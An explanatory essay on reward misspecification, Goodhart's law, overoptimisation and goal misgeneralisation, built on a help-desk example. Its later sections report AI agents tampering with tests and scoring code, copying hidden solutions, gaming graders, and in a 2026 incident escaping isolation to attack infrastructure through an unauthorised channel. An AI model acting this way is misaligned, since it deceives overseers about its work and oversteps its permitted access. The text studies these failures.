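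Controlled experiments disagree about whether greater capability makes a faulty reward more harmful. Larger networks did more harm in several of Pan and colleagues' environments, made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and did less harm in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The models' starting points may explain part of this. Pan and colleagues' driving agents learned to drive entirely from the faulty reward, while the language models in the other two studies had already learned from human text and examples what a decent answer looks like, which larger models learn better. If this explanation is right, capability helps as long as the policy stays near what it learned from people, but a faulty reward pulls it away.

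Suppose the help desk buys a better model that writes the discouraging reply once in 10,000 drafts instead of once in 1,000, and writes a careful fix slightly more often to make up the difference. With the same reward model, the best number of drafts rises only from about 18 to about 28, but the number beyond which the company would do better to send the first draft rises from about 400 to about 4,000. At 50,000 drafts, the new model does as badly as the old one did at 5,000.

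## Estimate how far true performance can fall

Optimising a faulty proxy further can improve the company's service less than you would expect from the score, leave it no better, or make it worse than it was at the start. The outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors become among the highest-scoring replies, and on whether the largest errors occur on bad replies.

For best-of-n, how far true performance can fall is determined by m(u), the average true value of the reference policy's possible replies to a message that have proxy score u. Drawing more drafts raises the winner's score but leaves m(u) unchanged, because best-of-n uses only the score to choose. In the invented help-desk example, m(5) is 5, m(8) is 8 and m(10) is −4, so true performance falls sharply once most winners score 10. If m(u) keeps rising with u, more drafts keep helping. If it falls back to the average for a random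 draft, the whole gain disappears, and if it falls further, the company would do better picking a draft at random.

A company knows least about m(u) at the highest scores, because the reference policy rarely produces replies that score that high. The company has to infer that end of the curve from the kind of errors the proxy makes.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a measure and a goal. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* variant, the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

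In the *causal* variant, an action changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. The help desk could do the same by hiding the button for reopening a ticket. In the *adversarial* variant, someone else with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

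The regressional and extremal variants can arise just from selecting among existing options. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues expected causal errors to look much like regressional ones in their curves. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

These categories describe how a measure fails, but not how much damage results. Two regressional errors of the same average size can cause very different amounts of damage.

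### Selection on error

To see how much independent noise in the proxy costs, let the proxy score be U = V + X, where V is a reply's true value and X is the proxy's error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we know only that V and X add up to u, we have no reason to expect more of one than of the other, so E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u]. These two expectations add up to u, which gives

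E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The curve m(u) is therefore a straight line. U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. So the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has an average proxy score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, and an average true value of half that, about 2.3.

| Drafts | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value if the proxy had no errors |
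|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A manager who expected 4.6 would be disappointed, but the service would still be much better than with one draft, and more drafts would improve it further. A noisier proxy makes the slope of m(u) smaller, but still positive. If the variance of the error is s times the variance of the true value, m(u) is u/(1 + s), so when the error has nine times the variance, the true gain is still a tenth of the apparent gain.

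*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. Here that means halving every score, which fixes the manager's expectations but doesn't change which draft wins. The correction can change the winner only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one draft scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 2, so the company should send the draft with the lower score.

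If the error in the proxy score is independent of the true value, selecting replies with high scores can't give a lower average true value than picking at random, whatever distributions the two follow. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the mathematics of selecting by a noisy measure, leaves the proof as an exercise. A reply with true value v scores above a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. A higher v lowers the error needed, so the replies that pass are at least as good on average as the rest.

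### Errors with heavy tails

This leaves open whether selection keeps helping. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 are also above 5, compared with 64% in a heavy-tailed distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for large x.

Suppose the true value is still standard normal but the error has this heavy tail. A reply could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value near 0 and an error near 10. An error of 10 is only about eight times rarer than an error of 5, whereas a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. Almost every reply that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a very large error. The average true value at a score of 10 is about 0.3, compared with 5 when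 the errors are normal, and at a score of 100 it is about 0.03.

The true value of the selected reply thus rises at first and then falls back towards its starting level. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for selection above a rising threshold. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the error instead has a tail lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

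El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. Selection is still guaranteed to do no worse than chance, because the average true value falls as the score rises beyond the peak, but not below that of a random draft.

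### Why a small KL divergence doesn't ensure a gain

Kwa and colleagues show that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its proxy score by exploiting those errors while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the error exceeds 1,000 in one of every million replies from the reference policy. A policy that writes such replies once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. Larger, rarer errors can produce the same gain with even less divergence. If errors above a million occur once in a trillion replies, raising that rate to once in a million also adds at least 1 to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1 requires a divergence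 of at least half a nat.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average proxy score with as little KL divergence as one likes. This part of the proof doesn't require independence. If the true value has a light tail, its average can hardly change under such a policy, even when the proxy score rises greatly. For a standard normal true value, a divergence of 0.006 nats allows the average to change by at most about 0.11 in either direction. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the same results, notes that the true value could fall without limit if disasters are also heavy-tailed.

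Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues describe them as only one family of high-scoring policies. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence grow, which might still raise the true value. A reader of the earlier account also objected that training would have to come across some of the extreme rewards, which developers could easily spot as outliers. Its authors accepted the criticism and changed their claim to say that such behaviour is "difficult" to detect, rather than "impossible". The objection seems right for today's training if someone looks at the outliers.

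Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 passages written by a chat model with the larger one. The larger model's scores on the passages and the smaller model's scores on random text were both close to normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

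They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two models. But both models are small by current standards, the search covered a tiny share of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

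Rewards tied to events in the world are more likely to cause trouble. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a bug in a physics simulator can produce rewards thousands of times larger than normal. This mechanism can't affect the help desk's reward because each ticket earns either one point or none. If the company instead rewarded the agent for money saved, one accounting error could outweigh the reward from a year of good replies.

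### Errors that go with bad replies

Optimising for ticket closure can still do harm, because its errors aren't independent of the true value. In the invented example, the proxy is exact for three plans but overrates the discouraging reply, which is the worst one, by 14 points. Selecting for a large error therefore selects the most harmful reply.

An evaluator that is right on average can have the same problem. Suppose every discouraging reply has a true value of −4, but half of them receive a score of 10 and the other half a score of −18. The errors average to zero, so an audit based on the average error would show no bias. Best-of-n still picks the discouraging replies that score 10, and with enough drafts the true value falls to −4 as before.

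Independence is therefore the assumption that matters most in the reassuring results, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. For example, unusual or elaborate replies may be both harder to judge and more consequential. In a comment on the earlier account, one of its authors argues that the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are. The company can investigate this by collecting the drafts whose proxy scores most exceed the experts' scores and seeing what they have in common. If they are ordinary replies that scored high by chance, further selection is probably wasteful but harmless. If they are mostly brush-offs, the company should expect further selection to lower true performance.

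### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can measure some features without error and still do harm if raising them uses up resources that other features need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem, and Neth's conditions for proxy failure build on that model. The paper's main example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four features, but the proxy counts only the first two. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100.

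Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the system starts with much more diversity and well-being than revenue and engagement. The starting numbers below are invented. Throughout the example, diversity equals well-being and revenue equals engagement.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.00 | 19.66 |
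| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a small increase in a measured feature reduces an unmeasured one by only 0.3 times as much, so the true value rises. At the top of the curve the reduction equals the increase, and by the fifth row it is seven times as large. Gaining the last 1% of proxy reward lowers the true value by 12%. The true value ends below where it started, which independent errors could never cause on average.

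If optimisation converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. As long as one of these features is above its minimum, the system can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted features can go. In the table, they can't go below zero, so the loss is modest. Suppose instead that the features have no minimum and that true value is a + c, where a is measured and c is omitted, with the resource limit eᵃ + eᶜ ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 4.6, when both features are about 2.3. If the optimiser pushes c down to −10, a rises to almost 3 and true value falls to about −7. Pushing c down to −20 lowers true value by about another 10 and raises a by only about two millionths.

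Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which losses of this kind have no limit. The true value and the resource cost must be continuous and increase with every feature. The proxy must leave out at least one feature, but be continuous and increase with every feature it counts, and the optimiser must push it as high as it can go. Under these assumptions, the Compactness condition, which Neth criticises, holds exactly when every such proxy can do unlimited damage. Unlimited damage means that, for any level of true value, however low, optimisation ends at or below that level if an omitted feature has a low enough floor.

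If resources trade at a constant rate, Compactness fails. With the limit a + c ≤ 20 and the same true value, an agent that starts at the limit can keep raising a forever by lowering c, while a + c stays at 20. The harm therefore comes both from the omission and from each further gain in the proxy requiring a larger drop in c.

One objection to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, raised in a comment, is that its model rules out improvements without a trade-off, such as sleeping in your bed instead of on the floor, so it is no surprise that gains in one feature must hurt another. This is partly unfair, because the model allows a starting state that leaves some of the budget unused, and an optimiser could use the remainder without harming anything. But the objection is right about the early stages. A help desk that wastes a lot of staff time could close more tickets and give better advice at the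 same time, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that could continue.

### The geometry of a falling reward

Karwowski and colleagues account for wrongly weighted features as well as missing ones. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the points that represent policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces. Its corners represent policies that never choose at random. The cleaning robot's attic-and-kitchen square is a simple example.

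Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 2 points and a clean kitchen at 1. The proxy gives 2 points for the attic but deducts half a point for cleaning the kitchen, perhaps because that uses water. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 points to the owner. It then changes its policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

At first the robot cleans the attic more often and the kitchen slightly less. By the time it always cleans the attic, it cleans the kitchen 37.5% of the time, and the true reward has risen to 2.375. The policy has then reached the edge of the square, and the only way to raise the proxy further is to move along that edge by cleaning the kitchen less often. At the corner, the robot never cleans the kitchen, and the true reward has fallen to 2.

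With more situations and actions, the path has more turns. The first stretch raises the true reward if it starts inside the polytope and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At each new face, the path takes the direction closest to the proxy's that the face allows, which may lower the true reward.

Each turn also lowers the proxy gain per unit of movement, which in the example drops from about 2.1 to 0.5 at the edge. Later stretches are therefore less closely aligned with the proxy and can more easily go against the true reward, so a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues. The turns also explain why similar rewards can lead to very different outcomes. If the proxy added half a point for the kitchen instead of deducting it, the robot would turn the other way at the edge and finish with both rooms clean.

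Actual training only approximates this path. The picture is still useful because it explains the decline without assuming noise or factual mistakes. The proxy has the same linear relation to visit frequencies everywhere, and true performance falls because there are no ways left to raise both rewards together.

### How often true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues saw such a decline in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The environments included square grids, grids with a cliff along one side, branching trees, and randomly generated transitions between up to 512 situations. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, made one the true reward, and built ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other.

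The figure counts any fall from an earlier peak, however small, so it measures how often declines happened but not how deep they were. To measure depth, Karwowski and colleagues scale true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract the final value from the peak. On this scale, the robot that stopped cleaning the kitchen lost 0.125 but still finished well above where it started.

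The four-fifths of cases without a fall aren't all successes, since true reward can stay low throughout when the proxy is poor. Falls could be less or more common in real systems. Designers choose proxies that look right in familiar behaviour, which should make the angle between proxy and true reward smaller than in random draws, but they then apply those proxies to much larger sets of policies.

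### Competence and catastrophe

In all these models, the system's capabilities limit the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when training a highly capable system to maximise a fixed proxy leads to a far worse result than leaving it untrained.

In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes and gives the agent a limited amount of information about these preferences. The agent turns this information into a proxy reward, learns how the environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

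Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference points. The first is the best value available from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second is the value when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences. That agent might change the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a chosen threshold between the two.

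Suppose only one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and a capable agent can reach each outcome in only one environment out of 100. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face. If the designer identifies ten safe outcomes and ranks them at the top of the proxy, there is a 90% chance that the agent can reach none of them. In that case, the agent pursues the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which is almost certainly unsafe because the designer has provided no information about it. The designer would need to identify 69 safe outcomes for an even chance that the agent can reach at least one. If the agent could reach each outcome in only one environment out of a billion, the designer would need to identify about 693 million.

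The theorem generalises this. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. Let t be the safety threshold, and let q be a number slightly above the value of maximising an unrelated reward. The information that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences, to keep performance at or above t, is at least

(1/p) × D(t, q),

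where D(t, q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability q. If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in 100, the proxy needs at least 400 bits, and with p at one in a billion it needs 4 billion.

An agent that lacks this information does worse the more competently it pursues the proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that some proxy with very little information can improve on the untrained policy if the optimisation is weak enough. The result doesn't apply to every proxy, but it is consistent with the other models, in which true performance rises before it falls.

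### Whether the catastrophe theorem describes real systems

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other. Human preferences plainly violate this assumption. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday, and a reward model can learn from comparisons only because preferences have such patterns.

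Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes. Every outcome in a group has the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The result then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that similar outcomes are about equally reachable, and that in the extreme case, where the agent can reach either all of a group or none of it, the requirement doesn't shrink.

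At the opposite extreme, if a group contains 1,000 outcomes and each is reachable 1% of the time independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 99.996% of the time, so the factor of 100 shrinks to almost 1. A broad group such as "the power stays on" is probably reachable in nearly every environment, because an electricity grid can stay on in many different ways. The large factor seems more plausible for goals that require an unusual combination of circumstances.

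The amount of information needed is also debatable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. But D grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are, so terabytes per outcome would require safe outcomes to be rarer than one in 2^(several trillion). The milder numbers above give 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Annotators who make 300,000 choices between two replies supply far less, at most 300,000 bits, but half a gigabyte is not obviously more than a language model could learn about people's preferences from a large collection of text.

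Other conditions are closer to practice. Companies train on rewards that they fix in advance, and capable agents are valuable largely because they can be rewarded for results that nobody knows how to achieve. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This is a thought experiment, but it requires only an agent with enough access and skill, not independent preferences.

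The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, and could revise the reward while the agent works, but the theorem doesn't cover revisions. It also doesn't directly cover a model that developers train for a limited time and then leave unchanged, since such a model may not maximise anything in use. Marklund and colleagues leave both cases to future work, but claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. That claim is too strong unless human preferences also meet the theorem's assumptions.

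Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) replaces the untrained policy in the model with a more natural baseline, the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. It compares this baseline with the value of a future unrelated to what people want. In a small grid example these values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that loses half the difference brings the value down to 3.9. A robot that breaks a vase also brings the value below the baseline, but by a negligible fraction of the difference.

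This helps bound the damage at the help desk. An agent that can only write replies and issue small refunds might lose the company its customers, which would be serious for the company but would destroy only a tiny part of what people have built. The catastrophe theorem is a good reason to ask what a system could reach before making it more capable, though it doesn't imply that every faulty reward will cause catastrophe.

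### Whether stronger optimisation is just distribution shift

Karwowski and colleagues write that optimising against a learned reward model "effectively constitutes a distributional shift". This is always true in the sense that an optimised policy gives high-scoring replies more often than the reference policy did. But people usually use "distributional shift" to also mean that the system has moved to unfamiliar cases where the proxy works less well.

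With normal errors, selecting the highest-scoring draft can lead to disappointment even when every case is familiar. The reference policy wrote all 1,000 drafts, and the rule that half of any score is luck holds for a draft that scores 1 as well as one that scores 4. A company could therefore estimate that rule from ordinary drafts and predict how far the winner would fall short of its score. The support agent's discouraging reply is also familiar, since the agent writes it once in a thousand drafts.

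Stronger optimisation often leads to states that were not seen before. The recommendation system ends with no diversity, a state its designers had probably never observed, and long reinforcement learning can produce replies that no practical number of drafts from the reference policy would include. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Estimating values between known points on a graph is fairly safe, while extending the line beyond them depends on its keeping the same shape.

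The distinction affects what data the company should collect. If the winning replies are familiar but overrated, scoring ordinary replies more carefully will reduce the error. If optimisation has produced a new kind of reply, more scores for the old kind may not help, and the experts need to score the new ones.

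## Find out whether the reward caused a failure

Suppose the company has extended its help desk to new work, the service has got worse, and staff have collected a few hundred bad replies. Correcting the reward will do little unless the reward favoured those replies. The agent may instead have learned the wrong goal from a sound reward, or it may lack the skill for the new work.

### Score the bad behaviour with the training reward

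The company should use the reward from training to score both the bad replies and the replies it would have wanted on the same tickets. It needs both sets of scores because a score is only high or low relative to others.

If a bad reply scores at least as high as the good one, the proxy is wrong about that case. In the invented help-desk example, the discouraging reply scores 10 and a careful fix scores 8, so the proxy is wrong there. If the bad reply scores clearly lower, the reward was right and the policy didn't do what the reward favoured. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward if the designer specified the wrong one, but poorly if the model is pursuing a different goal.

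After a low score, the company should ask whether the agent was competently pursuing a different goal. If the agent responds to every technical fault with a refund, but checks the account and pays the correct sum, it has learned the wrong goal. An agent that confuses two products and gives steps in an impossible order lacks skill.

Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed reactions to what was in front of it. If the reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable, the agent has learned a wrong goal. They tested this on a small grid with paths they had constructed themselves. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% to one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere.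 They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. In practice, an investigator has to guess the goal and then set up a case in which an agent with that goal would do something unusual.

A high score doesn't prove that training on the reward taught the agent the behaviour, since the agent may have picked it up earlier by imitating human transcripts. The company should check whether the behaviour became more common as training went on. Even if the behaviour gets a low score, the reward may still have caused it, because the agent may have learned it on other tasks where it scored well. The company should search its training records for similar behaviour and check what scores it received.

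### Restore the environment and the optimiser separately

Scoring doesn't show what exposed the failure. If the company changed both the customers and the amount of optimisation, it should repeat the failing cases with the original customers, then separately with the original amount of optimisation.

| Old environment, new optimiser | New environment, old optimiser | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|
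| Fails | Works | Stronger optimisation |
| Works | Fails | The new environment |
| Works | Works | The two changes together |
| Fails | Fails | Either change alone, or neither |

In the last row, the company has to restore both to find out whether the failure was there from the start. Restoring the optimiser means going back to the earlier number of drafts, or to a copy of the policy saved earlier in training. Each combination needs enough runs to measure how often the failure occurs, since it may be rare.

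These repeats can't replace the scoring step, because an agent can recover when its old environment returns whether its reward is good or wrong. Removing the lava would stop the literal robot in Lavaland from driving through it, but the robot's reward would still be wrong about lava.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and learned to finish them competently. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

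A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and reports that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of those coins by accident. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

Taking the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns nothing, so the reward ranks the two correctly. The agent has the skill to finish a level, and it succeeds again when the coin is back at the right-hand end. The new environment has therefore shown that the agent learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a trained policy competently pursues a wrong goal in a new setting even though the training reward was right.

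The agent might have learned to run right or to reach the end wall, and on ordinary levels these look the same. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which favours "run right". The *critic*, a part of the training system that predicts future reward, instead predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

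### Why a better formula would not have fixed CoinRun

The reward in CoinRun was already the true objective, so the designers had nothing to correct in it. Any reward calculated from behaviour gives the same total to two policies that behave identically on every training level. Running right and going for the coin both ended at the coin on every training level, so adding a bonus for approaching the coin or a penalty for missing it would not have distinguished them. A different formula might have changed what the agent learned first, and so by luck which goal it ended up with, but the designers couldn't have told which from the training scores.

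Moving the coin in some training levels makes an agent that ignores it earn less reward than one that seeks it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. The incentive was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in 55% of those levels, it would have lost its reward in only about 0.9% of all levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could later collect coins placed anywhere.

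The variation has to separate the intended goal from other goals the agent could learn instead. The original 100,000 levels varied greatly in layout, which taught the agent to handle obstacles but could not teach it that the coin mattered. Varying 2% of levels will also not be enough in every environment. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over increasingly large regions, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

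An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a useful step towards the intended goal. In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Similarly, a help-desk agent could learn to ask for account details because they were usually missing in training, then keep asking after the company had started supplying them.

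Sometimes the scoring step can't establish whether the agent failed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two.

### Whether a trained policy seeks reward

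The CoinRun agent earned its reward from coins and learned to run right. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a general argument about such cases in *Reward is not the optimization target*. It concerns training methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of them, each action changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, and α is a small constant. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. The reward only sets the size and sign of the adjustment. The trained policy can then act without any representation of reward, let alone a desire for it. In Turner's image, reward chisels patterns of thought into the network.

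Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. The formula supports only the weaker claim that they will not necessarily come to value it that way, because a policy that worked out what earned reward and did it would also get a lot of reward, and the formula would strengthen that policy too.

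Even the weaker claim matters for arguments that assume a perfect maximiser, as the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Marklund and colleagues do. A trained policy does what training has strengthened, and it may never have tried a trick that would score very well. To predict that the policy will use the trick, we need to explain how training would have found it, or something that generalises to it, as well as show that it scores highly.

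None of this weakens the case against selecting by a faulty proxy. Best-of-n picks the draft with the highest score, whatever the policy's goals are. The program search in *SpecBench* also selected by score, which is why it kept a table of stored answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens any exploit the policy happens to find, even if the policy doesn't model why the exploit was rewarded. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves come from best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and they don't depend on the policy's goals. Turner's essay also leaves out systems that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward.

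Recent experiments tested whether language models come to follow the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader (whatever awards the score) rewarded a certain coding style and that the developer preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference between the copies in how often they use the first style. If the first copy uses it in 70% of programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the developer's preferences would produce a gap in the other direction.

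Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In two tests, the later copy's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the earlier copy's did. In a separate example, a model late in training was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after seeing a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

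That answer is very close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, and the results make the strong version of the claim doubtful for large language models. The results don't show that the models valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count models that pursue reward as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible.

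Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit a reward without seeking it, for instance by skipping difficult tests out of habit. So when bad behaviour earns a high training score, the company can conclude that the reward favoured that behaviour, but it still doesn't know what the model was trying to achieve.

### Coding agents that exploit tests

METR tested agents on software and AI research tasks and found that some raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by obtaining an existing solution used to check their work. METR had already tried the tasks on people and other agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. The models knew that users didn't want them to cheat, so METR attributes the behaviour to misalignment with the user's goals rather than misunderstanding. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* supports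 this explanation. Of the five models it compares, o3 exploited its tasks by far the most, often after explicit instructions not to.

METR's scoring code gave the exploits high scores, so it was a faulty proxy for the task. But METR used those scores to evaluate the models, not to train them. To diagnose the cause, an investigator would need the developers' training rewards, which outsiders rarely see. Perhaps some training tasks rewarded similar exploits. Or perhaps passing the training tests always required doing the work, and the agents learned to pursue a pass, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. The transcripts are consistent with both explanations. In the first case the developer should repair the scoring, and in the second it should add tasks where passing the tests and doing the work require different behaviour.

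OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes a case where the training reward is known. An agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward, and training then reinforced the behaviour. The designers wanted a reconstruction, but a copy also earned the reward, so the fault was in the proxy. OpenAI adds that it is hard to draw the line in training, because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

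Anthropic reported in August 2026 that exploitation learned in flawed training tasks carried over to other settings. An agent could therefore cheat on a correctly scored task, where cheating earns no reward, because a different task had rewarded cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to retrieve a secret piece of data by exploiting one particular software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have,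 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Lack of skill doesn't explain this. The agents also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The test's own score doesn't explain the attack well either. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret data without using the flaw they were meant to exploit. METR understands that they could have submitted this data and received full marks, so the score was a faulty proxy for hacking skill. They didn't submit it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

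OpenAI's account of training is stronger evidence that rewards played a part. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main model and found that cheating increased during training and that, in at least one run, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems did too. In some cases that OpenAI examined, this behaviour earned a positive reward. We would expect this pattern if faulty rewards taught the agents to look for ways round a task. But a rise during training doesn't show how much of the later attack those rewards caused, since the model was also becoming more capable and persistent. METR did not check OpenAI's claims, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

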